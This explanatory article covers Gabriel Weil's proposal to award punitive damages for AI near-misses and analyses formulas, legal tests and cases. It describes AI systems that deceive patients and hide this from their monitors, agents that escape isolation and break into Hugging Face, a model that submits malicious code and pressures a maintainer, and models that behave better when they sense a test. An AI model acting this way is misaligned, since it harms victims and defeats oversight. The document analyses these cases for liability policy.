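# Punitive damages for AI near-misses and uninsurable catastrophic risk

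## What the proposal is and the problem it addresses

Punitive damages for AI near-misses are a proposed remedy in American injury law. They would apply when an AI system does limited harm in a way suggesting that it could have caused a disaster. The company responsible would pay for the injury and also for the risk it imposed on everyone else. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro University Law Center, has developed the idea since 2024 to address a gap in ordinary liability. An AI disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay, or could leave no court in which to sue. Courts have long awarded punitive damages, but using them to charge for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe that did not happen would be new.

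### Torts, damages, judges and juries

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Suits against a driver over a crash, a surgeon over a botched operation or a manufacturer over a dangerous product are all tort suits, as Weil explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Most injury suits are based on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. For a few unusually dangerous activities, courts instead apply strict liability, under which the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Standard examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which Weil also uses when discussing AI in *Your AI Breaks It?*.

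Liability rules determine whether a defendant must pay, and damages rules determine how much. In *Perspectives on the Future of Tort Damages*, Schwartz and Appel point out that the expected total often decides whether anyone sues. Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's loss, in theory leaving the plaintiff as well off as if the injury had never happened. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant and deter others.

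The judge decides questions of law and the jury decides questions of fact, so the jury decides whether the company was careless and how much it owes. The judge decides whether punitive damages are available at all, and current law requires malice or recklessness for them. The judge can also overturn an amount that no reasonable jury could have reached, and must keep punitive awards within constitutional limits.

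Weil's argument rests on an economic view of tort law, in which a damages award works like a price. A developer and its customers collect most of the benefit of a new AI system, while strangers bear part of the risk, which economists call an externality. If the developer must pay for the harm it causes, it will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Many lawyers think tort law is mainly about justice between the person who caused an injury and the person who suffered it. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) places that idea at the core of tort doctrine in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, but he allows that preventing harm may matter more for gigantic risks, such as a biological catastrophe.

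### The judgment-proof problem

The price mechanism fails when the defendant cannot pay. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell observed that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, because either way he loses everything he has. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

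In Shavell's model, a firm spends *x* on care, and an accident causing harm *L* then happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. If it is neutral about risk, it will minimise *x + p(x)y*, so the care it takes does not depend on how far *L* exceeds *y*.

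An AI developer with $5 billion in assets and no insurance can lose at most $5 billion to lawsuits after a disaster. A precaution that cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point is therefore worth at most $50 million to the developer, whether the disaster would cost $10 billion or $10 trillion. To society, the precaution is worth $100 million in the first case and $100 billion in the second. If the disaster is human extinction, the developer's owners would also lose their own lives, which deters them somewhat, but nobody would be left to sue them for the other deaths.

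Two distortions follow, and Shavell illustrated both with a power company. A utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would bear only a small share of them. It may also spend too little on the plant's safety. The utility will be reluctant to insure against the full losses, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on others. For a person with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of cover, that share of the premium is 70%.

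Legislatures often respond by requiring minimum assets or compulsory insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, argues that both can shut out poorer parties whose activities are worth having, and that insurance improves care only where the insurer can see how much care the customer takes. A stricter limit for AI is the size of available policies. Weil told AXRP that existing ones top out at around $10 billion. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh regulations, so a policy of that size would cover about 1,000 deaths. The uninsurable risks he has in mind therefore begin well short of extinction. They include a collapse that stops the courts from working, and also a disaster that kills a million people but leaves every institution intact except the company that caused it. The threshold for uninsurable risk can change,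 so a developer that showed it could buy $100 billion of cover would face ordinary compensatory liability up to that amount.

Shavell's model complicates part of Weil's program. In that model, the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful firm avoids negligence liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only lowers the chance of having to pay. Ramakrishnan applies the point to AI with a hypothetical developer that has less than $1 trillion and can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion under one and $5 trillion under the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Strict liability gives the firm no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves the firm's odds of persuading a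 jury that it took reasonable care.

That advantage is real but weakens as the stakes grow. In the same model, a firm whose assets are small enough relative to the harm will still be negligent, because due care costs more than the firm has to lose. A negligence suit, like any other, also needs a surviving plaintiff.

### Charging for the risk before the disaster

Weil proposes to avoid this problem by collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. Even if nobody could enforce a judgment afterward, a court can charge a developer for the risk when it decides a case about a smaller, related harm. Weil's follow-up post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, states that the aim is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

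His main illustration comes from *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024). A company gives an AI system the job of running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When the system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives and coerces patients into joining instead of reporting the problem to the people overseeing it. It hides what it has done from them and from a second, less capable AI system assigned to monitor it. The patients suffer terrible side effects and sue.

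Researchers would call the system misaligned, since it pursued its task by means its deployers never wanted. Its misalignment came to light in a single drug trial, with relatively little harm. A system with longer-term goals, or a better understanding of its own situation, might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. The deployers probably could not have been confident beforehand that their system would fail in the less harmful way, and Weil wants to charge them for taking that risk.

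In his example, 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm, meaning the probability multiplied by the size, is $2 billion. Each patient would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, and the company would pay $2.01 billion instead of $10 million. A firm with $5 billion could pay that, though painfully, but it could not pay $1 trillion.

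The example simplifies Weil's formula by charging the whole $2 billion to one group of patients' injuries. The full formula spreads the expected harm over all the injuries in which it could be charged, and puts more of it on those whose prevention would also have made the catastrophe less likely. The example also takes the 0.2% as given. Weil concedes that estimating such a number is formidably hard, but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, if only implicitly. A jury at least makes its estimate after seeing one way in which the system failed.

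This mechanism also has a limit. If the catastrophe in the example caused $10 trillion in harm, the same 0.2% would produce a bill of $20 billion, and the $5 billion firm would again be judgment-proof. The limit depends on how often near-misses happen. Weil estimates that if there are 1,000 near-misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms 1,000 times the largest insurable one, because each case has to carry only a thousandth of the total. With insurance available up to $10 billion, that limit is $10 trillion. With only ten near-misses per catastrophe, it falls to $100 billion, which is less than the harm in most of the AI scenarios that worry people.

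### From "foom liability" to Weil's article

The economist Robin Hanson published a similar idea in *Foom Liability* (2023), the year before Weil's first draft. Hanson addressed one scenario, "foom", in which an AI system tasked with improving itself suddenly becomes enormously more capable. Its values change along the way, its owners notice nothing alarming until it can resist them, and it then kills everyone. Hanson thought this less likely than many others did, and looked for a policy that would do little harm if he was right and help a great deal if he was wrong.

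He reasoned that such a specific story should have many partial versions, in which the AI tries to hide its plans and fails, or fights for control and loses. If owners had to pay heavily for these, and more heavily the closer they came to the full disaster, he expected them to work to avoid the full disaster too. He proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and a formula for the damages, *D = (M + H) × F^N*. *H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose the constants *M*, which must be above zero, and *F*, which must be above one. *N* is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the system was self-improving, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived intentionally, had negligent monitoring, changed greatly in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from people other than its owners.

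Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, said he could see such a regime helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A reply on the discussion site LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggested making the most ambitious laboratories insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Weil puts the top of the existing insurance market at about $10 billion.

In the clinical trial, the AI system acted as an agent and deceived intentionally, and a jury might also find negligent monitoring, which would make *N* 3 in Hanson's formula. With *M* at $1 million and *F* at 2, the owner would owe $88 million for the $10 million of harm. To reach roughly the $2 billion in Weil's version, *F* would have to be about 5.7. But with that value, the owner would owe about $12 trillion for the same harm if all eight conditions were present, which no one could collect.

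Hanson wanted a formula in order to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told AXRP that several of the conditions come in degrees (a system can be somewhat self-improving), that weighting them equally is hard to defend, and that the result tracks the actual risk only loosely. Under Weil's own rule, the jury would estimate the risk directly, which is a better target but harder to do. Under Hanson's rule, the jury doesn't have to estimate the chance of doom, though whoever sets *F* has in effect already done so. Weil accepts that a predictable formula would be worth having if it tracked the risk well enough, but he doubts that anyone can devise one yet.

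Hanson's rule would need a statute, because judges are unlikely to bind juries to one person's formula on their own. Weil's could in principle come from state courts. They would have to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that strict liability applied. They would also have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages and let juries consider a catastrophe that did not occur when setting them. Weil still prefers legislation, which can set the rule before the first injury and require insurance that scales with a model's capabilities.

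The proposal's title has changed more than its substance. The first draft, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), is dated 13 January 2024 and already contained the strict liability, the insurance requirement and the punitive damages. It also suggested sending part of each punitive award to an AI safety fund. Hanson similarly added to his post that June that much of the money should go to a more diffuse recipient than the victims. The notice for a February 2026 Harvard talk, the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists the same main elements as the first draft. Ramakrishnan cites the current version as "Closing the AI Accountability Gap: Strict Liability and Punitive Damages for Advanced Artificial Intelligence", forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, and also cites a separate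 July 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues for strict liability alone.

### Rival views of what liability is for

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI governance, supplemented by regulation, subsidies and treaties. He argues that the laboratories know more than any regulator about how to make their systems safer, and that liability gives them a motive to use that knowledge and add to it. He does not think liability can solve every problem, and in *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) names public goods as the first exception. In other essays he gives the example of safety research that benefits every developer, so each is tempted to leave it to the others.

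Weil's *Centerpiece* essay replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mostly as a stopgap until governments put proper regulation in place. In a later article of his own, Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models, since whatever they find may become evidence against them. Cristian Trout would have the government insure the risks that private insurers cannot.

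## Choosing the lawsuits that qualify

Punitive damages scaled to a catastrophe can be awarded only in an ordinary injury case, and most AI injury cases would be unsuitable. Current law limits punitive damages to defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that limit and instead require that whatever precautions would have prevented the plaintiff's injury would also have made an uninsurable catastrophe less likely. Several of the best-known AI incidents pass one of these tests and fail the other.

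### How bad the conduct must be

The conduct test usually comes from section 908 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American injury law that courts may adopt. It is published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Section 908, which a Pennsylvania court quoted in *Kirkbride v. Lisbon Contractors*, allows punitive damages only for outrageous behaviour that comes from an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Most states do not require actual malice, as the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Smith v. Wade* (1983). But ordinary carelessness is not enough, and LSU Law Center's *Punitive Damages* lists inadvertence, mistakes and errors of judgment among the things that do not qualify.

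Most AI cases would therefore depend on recklessness, which the Restatement defines as conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm. According to Rapp's *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, courts have interpreted the key elements of that definition inconsistently. For AI, the most troublesome word is "substantial". Bexis, a blogger who writes from the perspective of drug and device makers, collected the wording that different states use. New York requires a risk so great that harm was highly probable, Ohio a great probability of substantial harm, and Alabama an injury that will likely or probably result. Some judges have applied such words literally. A federal appeals court applying Alabama law reversed a punitive award against a breast implant maker because slightly under 1% of the implants ruptured. Another court rejected punitive damages over a drug that raised the incidence of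 invasive breast cancer by 0.42%.

On that reading, the test would exclude the risks that Weil wants to charge for, such as the 0.2% chance of catastrophe in his clinical trial example. A plaintiff could still meet the test by proving recklessness about the injury that did happen. If the developer knew that its system would probably deceive patients, that would satisfy it, and the 0.2% would affect only the size of the award. New York plaintiffs would have to argue this way, because in an asbestos case the state's highest court looked at the risk to the particular workers who sued. Texas has been more open to claims based on rare disasters. In 1994 its Supreme Court required an extreme risk but considered both the likelihood and the size of the possible harm, so a 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar loss might be enough.

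Hawaii has gone further. In a business dispute, its Supreme Court adopted a draft successor to section 908 (American Law Institute, *Supreme Court of Hawai'i Adopts Draft § 39 of the Restatement*, 2025). The new rule covers reckless disregard of a substantial risk to the plaintiff "or others", as well as conduct that is otherwise outrageous or malicious. A plaintiff in Hawaii could therefore cite the risk a developer posed to strangers, though that risk would still have to be substantial.

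California matters most, since OpenAI and several of its rivals have their headquarters there. Section 3294 of its Civil Code (reproduced by FindLaw) requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. To win punitive damages from a company, the plaintiff must also tie that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent. Proof that an engineer knowingly switched off a safeguard would not be enough unless someone senior had authorised or ratified it. The Judicial Council of California's *Punitive Damages* (2007), a model jury instruction, defines knowing disregard as awareness of the "probable dangerous consequences" of one's conduct, so the difficulty with small probabilities arises here too.

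Weil expects few AI plaintiffs to pass this test, and he thinks it is the wrong one. He told AXRP that the best reason for punitive damages is that compensation alone would deter too little, which can be true however innocent the defendant is. If only one victim in 10,000 sues, the defendant pays far less than the harm it does. Shavell and his fellow economist Mitchell Polinsky made a similar argument in the 1990s, but Weil concedes that courts did not follow it.

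In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that judges could apply strict liability to AI alone, because the law already singles out particular dangerous activities. They have no similar way to drop the recklessness requirement for punitive damages in AI cases and keep it everywhere else. A court that dropped it, as he proposes, would change the rule for every negligence suit in the state, which is one reason he thinks legislatures are the more likely route.

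Ramakrishnan thinks existing law already reaches further than Weil thinks. Suppose a developer admits that its model was dangerous but argues that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour that injured the plaintiff. Weil believes this argument would often defeat a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan believes it would "invite a punitive damages award", because the company would be admitting that it released a model whose dangers it could not control. He adds that a flagrant malfunction suggests either that the developer skipped a precaution that would have exposed the danger, or that it knew of a highly significant risk and released the model anyway. Proof of such knowledge, he writes, might well justify punitive damages.

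His argument is persuasive where the company knew the danger was large. It is much weaker against a developer that tested honestly, estimated the chance of disaster at one in 10,000 and went ahead. Ramakrishnan found no AI company that had tried the defence, so courts have not had to decide the point. In the cases he found, the developers said they had taken reasonable precautions.

A plaintiff will therefore usually need the company's own records to show what it knew, which adds to Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage developers from looking for problems. Weil's rule would reduce the advantage of not knowing, because developers would pay for risks they should have known about as well as those they knew about.

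### Whether the same precautions would prevent a catastrophe

If courts dropped the recklessness test, they would need another way to keep punitive awards scaled to catastrophic risk out of routine product suits. In a comment under his own post, Weil suggests asking what the developer could most cheaply have done to further reduce the plaintiff's kind of injury. Punitive damages would apply only to the extent that those measures would also have reduced the uninsurable risk.

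He measures the connection as an elasticity. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. A lower elasticity makes the award smaller, and an elasticity of zero removes it.

The result depends heavily on which precaution is cheapest. In the clinical trial, the developer might have protected patients by having a nurse telephone each recruit, which would have stopped the fraud but not corrected the system's tendency to deceive the people and software monitoring it. Or the developer might have found out why the system deceived them and retrained it, which would also have reduced the chance of something much worse. If the telephone calls were cheaper, the elasticity would be low and the case would support only a small award, however alarming the deception was.

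That outcome follows from the purpose of the award, though it may seem perverse. A developer facing a huge penalty for that injury would pay for the telephone calls and leave the system as it was. Weil worries that companies will respond this way, eliminating the small incidents without making the large ones less likely. He therefore wants the elasticity to count heavily in the calculation.

Developers could also argue that their system would never have gone further than it did. An AI whose only goal is to finish one drug trial has no reason to seize power. Weil accepts that a developer may not have risked anything terrible if it can show that it was very confident of this beforehand, but he doubts that many could. The defence would be weaker in the second example he gives AXRP, in which a system scams people online to accumulate resources, and perhaps takes over the server it runs on, before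 anyone shuts it down.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In August 2026, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

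The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, a database and some source-code repositories, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software changes among those shipped.

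California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The suit is pending, but it could not produce the kind of award that Weil proposes. California's Civil Code provides for punitive damages "in addition to the actual damages", and none of the remedies Bonta seeks would compensate an injured plaintiff. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta asks the court to end a public nuisance (abatement), order OpenAI to do or stop doing something (an injunction), and impose fines that the state collects (civil penalties). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to.

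Private claimants are the better candidates. Hugging Face could sue for the cost of investigating and repairing the breach, and the owners of the five datasets might also have claims. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) mentions four other services that the agents breached, and their operators might have claims too.

But their losses would mostly be staff time and money, and negligence law compensates purely financial losses much less readily than bodily injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. The claimants could instead allege trespass to their computers, but trespass requires intent, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend the break-in. Fortune notes that the law has not settled whether the agents count as an extension of the company.

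Proof of the state's allegations would greatly help a private plaintiff on the conduct test. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when experimenting with its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would point to recklessness, but missing them might be only negligence. He also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. A plaintiff would want to know how many of those incidents came before July and which senior people knew about them. OpenAI says that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that every major laboratory has identified the same problem.

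The connection with catastrophic risk is much easier to show. The obvious precautions are stronger isolation and monitoring that detects an escape before the victim reports it, and both would also help against a system trying to do far more damage. OpenAI could argue that closing one security gap would have prevented this attack, and that agents trying to learn their score were not trying to take over anything. The state's allegation that experimental agents also obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI weakens the first argument. The break-in is a strong example of a near-miss, but the case for recklessness is uncertain and the claimants' losses are probably small.

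### The UK AI Security Institute test

Another incident that month came even closer to Weil's idea of a near-miss but provides less basis for a lawsuit. While the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in its October 2026 account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm resulted.

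The maintainer is the natural claimant, but without harm there would be nothing to compensate. A negligence claim requires an injury, and California's statute provides for punitive damages in addition to actual damages. Choosing a defendant is also difficult. Weil told AXRP that an injured person could potentially sue everyone in the chain from the developer to the deployer, but the deployer here was a government, and he warns elsewhere that many governments are shielded from liability.

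The institute's replays of the scenario are relevant to the second test. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A simple warning in the instructions was therefore not an adequate precaution. Retraining the model might have been adequate, and would plausibly have reduced larger risks too, but switching off internet access would have been easy and would have prevented this attack. Whether running the test that way was reckless depends on what the institute and Anthropic knew about the model beforehand. A court is unlikely to reach either question, because nobody has a loss to claim for.

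### Chatbot suicides and delusions

The chatbot suits, by contrast, involve grave injuries but have a weaker link to catastrophe. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the estate of a teenager who killed himself alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. Ramakrishnan lists at least six later suits against OpenAI and describes such complaints as blaming the company for suicides or homicide. Some allege that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions. Families have also sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion service Character.AI. Futurism reported in October 2026 that the company had become insolvent (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), which may leave little for those plaintiffs to collect.

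A death is a substantial loss, although Weil notes that tort judgments tend to value a life at somewhat less than US agencies do, largely because they leave out its value to the person who died. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, relatives suing for wrongful death can recover punitive damages only if the death was a homicide for which the defendant was convicted of a felony. The dead person's estate can seek punitive damages for wrongs done before the death, so the estate would normally have to seek any catastrophe-scaled award.

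The allegations about conduct are stronger than in most injury suits. The Raine complaint alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up the launch of the GPT-4o model to beat Google by one day, cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. If a jury accepted this, it could find conscious disregard by an officer of the company, as California requires. OpenAI denies being careless and says in its answer that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed.

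Whether these deaths were near-misses for something larger depends on which precaution the jury considers. A safeguard that detects when a user is in distress could prevent many such deaths, and Ramakrishnan observes that several developers have now installed such monitoring. This safeguard would not reduce the risk of a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Longer safety testing before release might reduce all of these risks, but only if the testers also looked for signs of the larger ones.

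OpenAI would emphasise the distress safeguard, while the plaintiffs would emphasise the rushed testing. The safeguard seems the more cost-effective way to prevent these injuries, so the elasticity is probably low. Ordinary punitive damages would fit the alleged conduct better than an award for catastrophic risk. With any larger sum, courts would also have to decide how to divide one model's penalty among so many plaintiffs.

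### Crashes and false statements

A lawsuit can pass the conduct test without any link to catastrophe, as driver-assistance crashes show. In Benavides v. Tesla, a car on Autopilot killed a young woman and badly injured her companion, and a Florida federal jury awarded both compensatory and punitive damages. The claimants were easy to identify and their losses were severe. But the likely precautions, such as checking that the driver is paying attention or restricting the system to suitable roads, would not reduce the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe. A narrow driving system can kill many people one crash at a time, but insurers are used to paying for crashes. Ramakrishnan makes a similar distinction between narrow systems and general-purpose models, some of whose risks are vast.

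Lawsuits over false statements by chatbots usually fall even further short of qualifying. In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not publish the claim, and in 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI. Even if the host had shown a loss, the remedy would have been better accuracy and clearer warnings about errors. These have little to do with catastrophic risk unless the system made the false claim for some purpose of its own, rather than because it predicted text badly. If an agent spread the same lie to discredit someone who was trying to shut it down, the defamation suit would fit Weil's proposal much better than Walters did.

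### Catastrophes without warning

All of this assumes that a smaller injury comes first. Some dangers may give no such warning, and Weil concedes that his remedy would then deter too little. The remedy does not require many cases, but Weil told AXRP that for each system there should be a high probability of a near-miss before the catastrophe. If the liability rule is clear in advance, expecting to pay could be enough to make a developer careful, even if no court ever awarded the money. But a developer that is confident no near-miss will occur would not expect to pay.

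Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, suggested that very capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that even these systems could try and fail, or have goals so short-term that they did not mind being caught. He also suggested that developers would still have reason to be careful if a slightly different system was likely to produce near-misses, because they could not be sure which kind they had built. But he acknowledged that some kinds of failure may have no smaller version, and that nobody knows how common these are.

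The evidence from 2026 is mixed on this point. If OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, warnings of that kind are not rare now. But the UK institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The models may have improved, or they may behave better when they recognise a test. In the second case, the warnings would become rarer while the danger remained.

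Some near-misses also serve as warnings without giving anyone grounds to sue. The UK incident alarmed its investigators but caused no loss to sue over, and if police stop a terrorist before he uses an AI-designed weapon, there is no injured plaintiff. This lowers the limit on what punitive damages can cover. If only 1% of near-misses injured someone who could sue, the $10 trillion limit that follows from Weil's more hopeful figures would fall to $100 billion.

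If AI capabilities jumped suddenly, the first suits might not finish before the catastrophe, even if there were victims to bring them. This is another reason for Weil's preference for legislation, since compulsory insurance would make developers pay something before anyone was hurt. Where near-misses are unlikely, he suggests considering requiring developers to get government approval before release, as drug companies do.

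## Calculating the award

When an injury case qualifies, the jury still has to set the amount of punitive damages. Economists designed their standard rule for defendants who cause harm and escape liability. A developer that narrowly avoided a catastrophe is in a different position, so Weil devised another formula.

### The standard multiplier

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability for the harm. If a firm causes harm *H* and has probability *p* of being held liable, total damages should be *H/p*. Of that total, *H* compensates the victim and the rest is punitive.

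*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) illustrates the rule with a firm that has a 1% chance of leaking toxic waste and causing $6 million of damage. Altering its operations would limit the damage to $5 million and lower the expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so the alteration is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. A firm that always paid for its leaks would save $10,000 in expected liability. A firm that had to pay only a quarter of the time would save $2,500, and would turn down an alteration costing $5,000. If the court multiplies damages by four, the saving goes back to $10,000. With a punitive multiplier of four, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is three to one.

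Craswell thinks the multiplier is almost never strictly necessary, because worse conduct is usually more likely to be punished. Suppose the alteration also lowered the firm's chance of having to pay from 25% to 20%. The alteration would then save the firm $5,000 even without a multiplier, and doubling the damages would be enough. The traditional rule works in such cases only if the court recalculates the multiplier for each defendant, and Craswell found that few legal systems, if any, do this.

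The rule fails more completely for a near-miss. Suppose an AI system does $50 million of harm, and every victim sues and wins. The multiplier makes up for victims who don't collect, and here there are none. So *p* is 1, *H/p* is $50 million, and the rule allows no punitive damages, however much more harm the system might have done.

The formula *H/p* also fails when applied to the catastrophe itself. After human extinction *p* is zero, so *H/p* is undefined. After a disaster that killed a million people, courts might always hold the developer liable, but it could pay only a fraction of the damages, so multiplying them would only increase the unpaid amount.

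Bhole and Wagner report in *On the consideration of potential harm in the award of punitive damages* that economists have mostly concluded that punitive damages should not depend on potential harm, although several studies have found that juries and courts do consider it. The economists' view makes sense if the defendant pays in full whenever the larger harm happens, because also charging for it when it doesn't happen would charge twice. Bhole and Wagner identify an exception, in which the damages multiplier falls as the actual harm rises. An uninsurable catastrophe resembles an extreme version of that exception, since the share of the harm the defendant pays shrinks towards zero as the harm grows.

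### Weil's formula

Weil starts from the total. He adds up the expected harm from every catastrophe for which no court could make the developer pay, then divides the sum among the people who can sue. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives each plaintiff's punitive damages as

*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

- *S* is the amount this plaintiff receives on top of compensation.
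- *N* is the total expected harm, from the developer's conduct, that courts could not practically make it pay for.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total compensable harm from the same conduct, so *CP/CT* is the plaintiff's share of it.
- *EP* is the elasticity already described, which measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk.
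- *EA* is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable injuries, so *EP/EA* is the relative elasticity.

Weil wants the jury to estimate *N* as of the day the developer trained or released the system, using what the developer knew or should have known then. The near-miss should not change the estimate, because the developer did not have that information when it took the risk. A near-miss is evidence that the system was badly misaligned, but it also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, since the developer will probably recall and retrain it.

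For a worked example, Weil suggested in his AXRP interview a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system kills a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that it causes human extinction. In a real trial, experts would have to supply such numbers. At $10 million a life, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that is an expected harm of $1 billion. The deaths of 8 billion people are a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of that is an expected harm of $80 billion. *N* is the sum, $81 billion.

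The $80 quadrillion is several hundred times what the world produces in a year, so it looks meaningless as a debt. The $81 billion is easier to interpret because it comes to about $10 for each person alive. Agencies derive the $10 million figure from what people will pay or accept for small changes in their own risk of dying, and at that rate a one-in-a-million risk is worth $10. Using the American figure for everyone doesn't account for people in poorer countries having less to spend on safety.

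Suppose the near-miss did $50 million of compensable harm and one plaintiff suffered $2 million of it, or 4%. If her injury's elasticity, which measures its link to the uninsurable risk, is average, she receives 4% of $81 billion, or $3.24 billion, in punitive damages. That is 1,620 times her compensatory damages, far beyond the ratio courts now allow under the Constitution. If the elasticity is half the average, she receives $1.62 billion.

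In that case the other plaintiffs receive more, and the total for all plaintiffs should still be $81 billion. The total stays the same only if *EA* is an average weighted by the size of each injury, which Weil does not specify. Suppose one plaintiff has a $40 million injury with an elasticity of 1, and another has a $10 million injury with an elasticity of 0.2. A simple average gives 0.6, and the two awards add up to about $113 billion. The weighted average is 0.84, and the awards add up to $81 billion.

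Few companies could pay such a sum. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Weil for The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, said that such a judgment could in theory threaten the existence of even the richest companies.

### Expected harm or actual harm

Weil uses *CT* for both expected and actual harm. He defines it as the total *expected* compensable harm, but later writes that it should not be hard to estimate, because the developer will presumably withdraw the system after the incident. The jury would then only need to work out "how much legally compensable harm the system has actually done".

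For a system that injures thousands of people in routine use, expected and actual harm will be close, because the total is fairly predictable. For a rare event, they differ widely. Suppose that when the developer released the system, the $50 million near-miss had a 10% chance of happening and no other compensable harm was likely. The expected harm was then $5 million. If *CT* is $5 million, the developer owes $810 billion in punitive damages when the near-miss happens, or $81 billion on average given the 90% chance of owing nothing. If *CT* is the actual $50 million, the developer owes $81 billion when the near-miss happens, or $8.1 billion on average.

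The difference could decide whether the developer releases the system. Weil described to AXRP a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. Its expected profit is $50 billion, which is less than $81 billion but more than $8.1 billion. The company should therefore hold back if *CT* means expected harm, at least if it could pay the full amount. If *CT* means actual harm, it should go ahead, even though the gamble is bad for the world on these figures.

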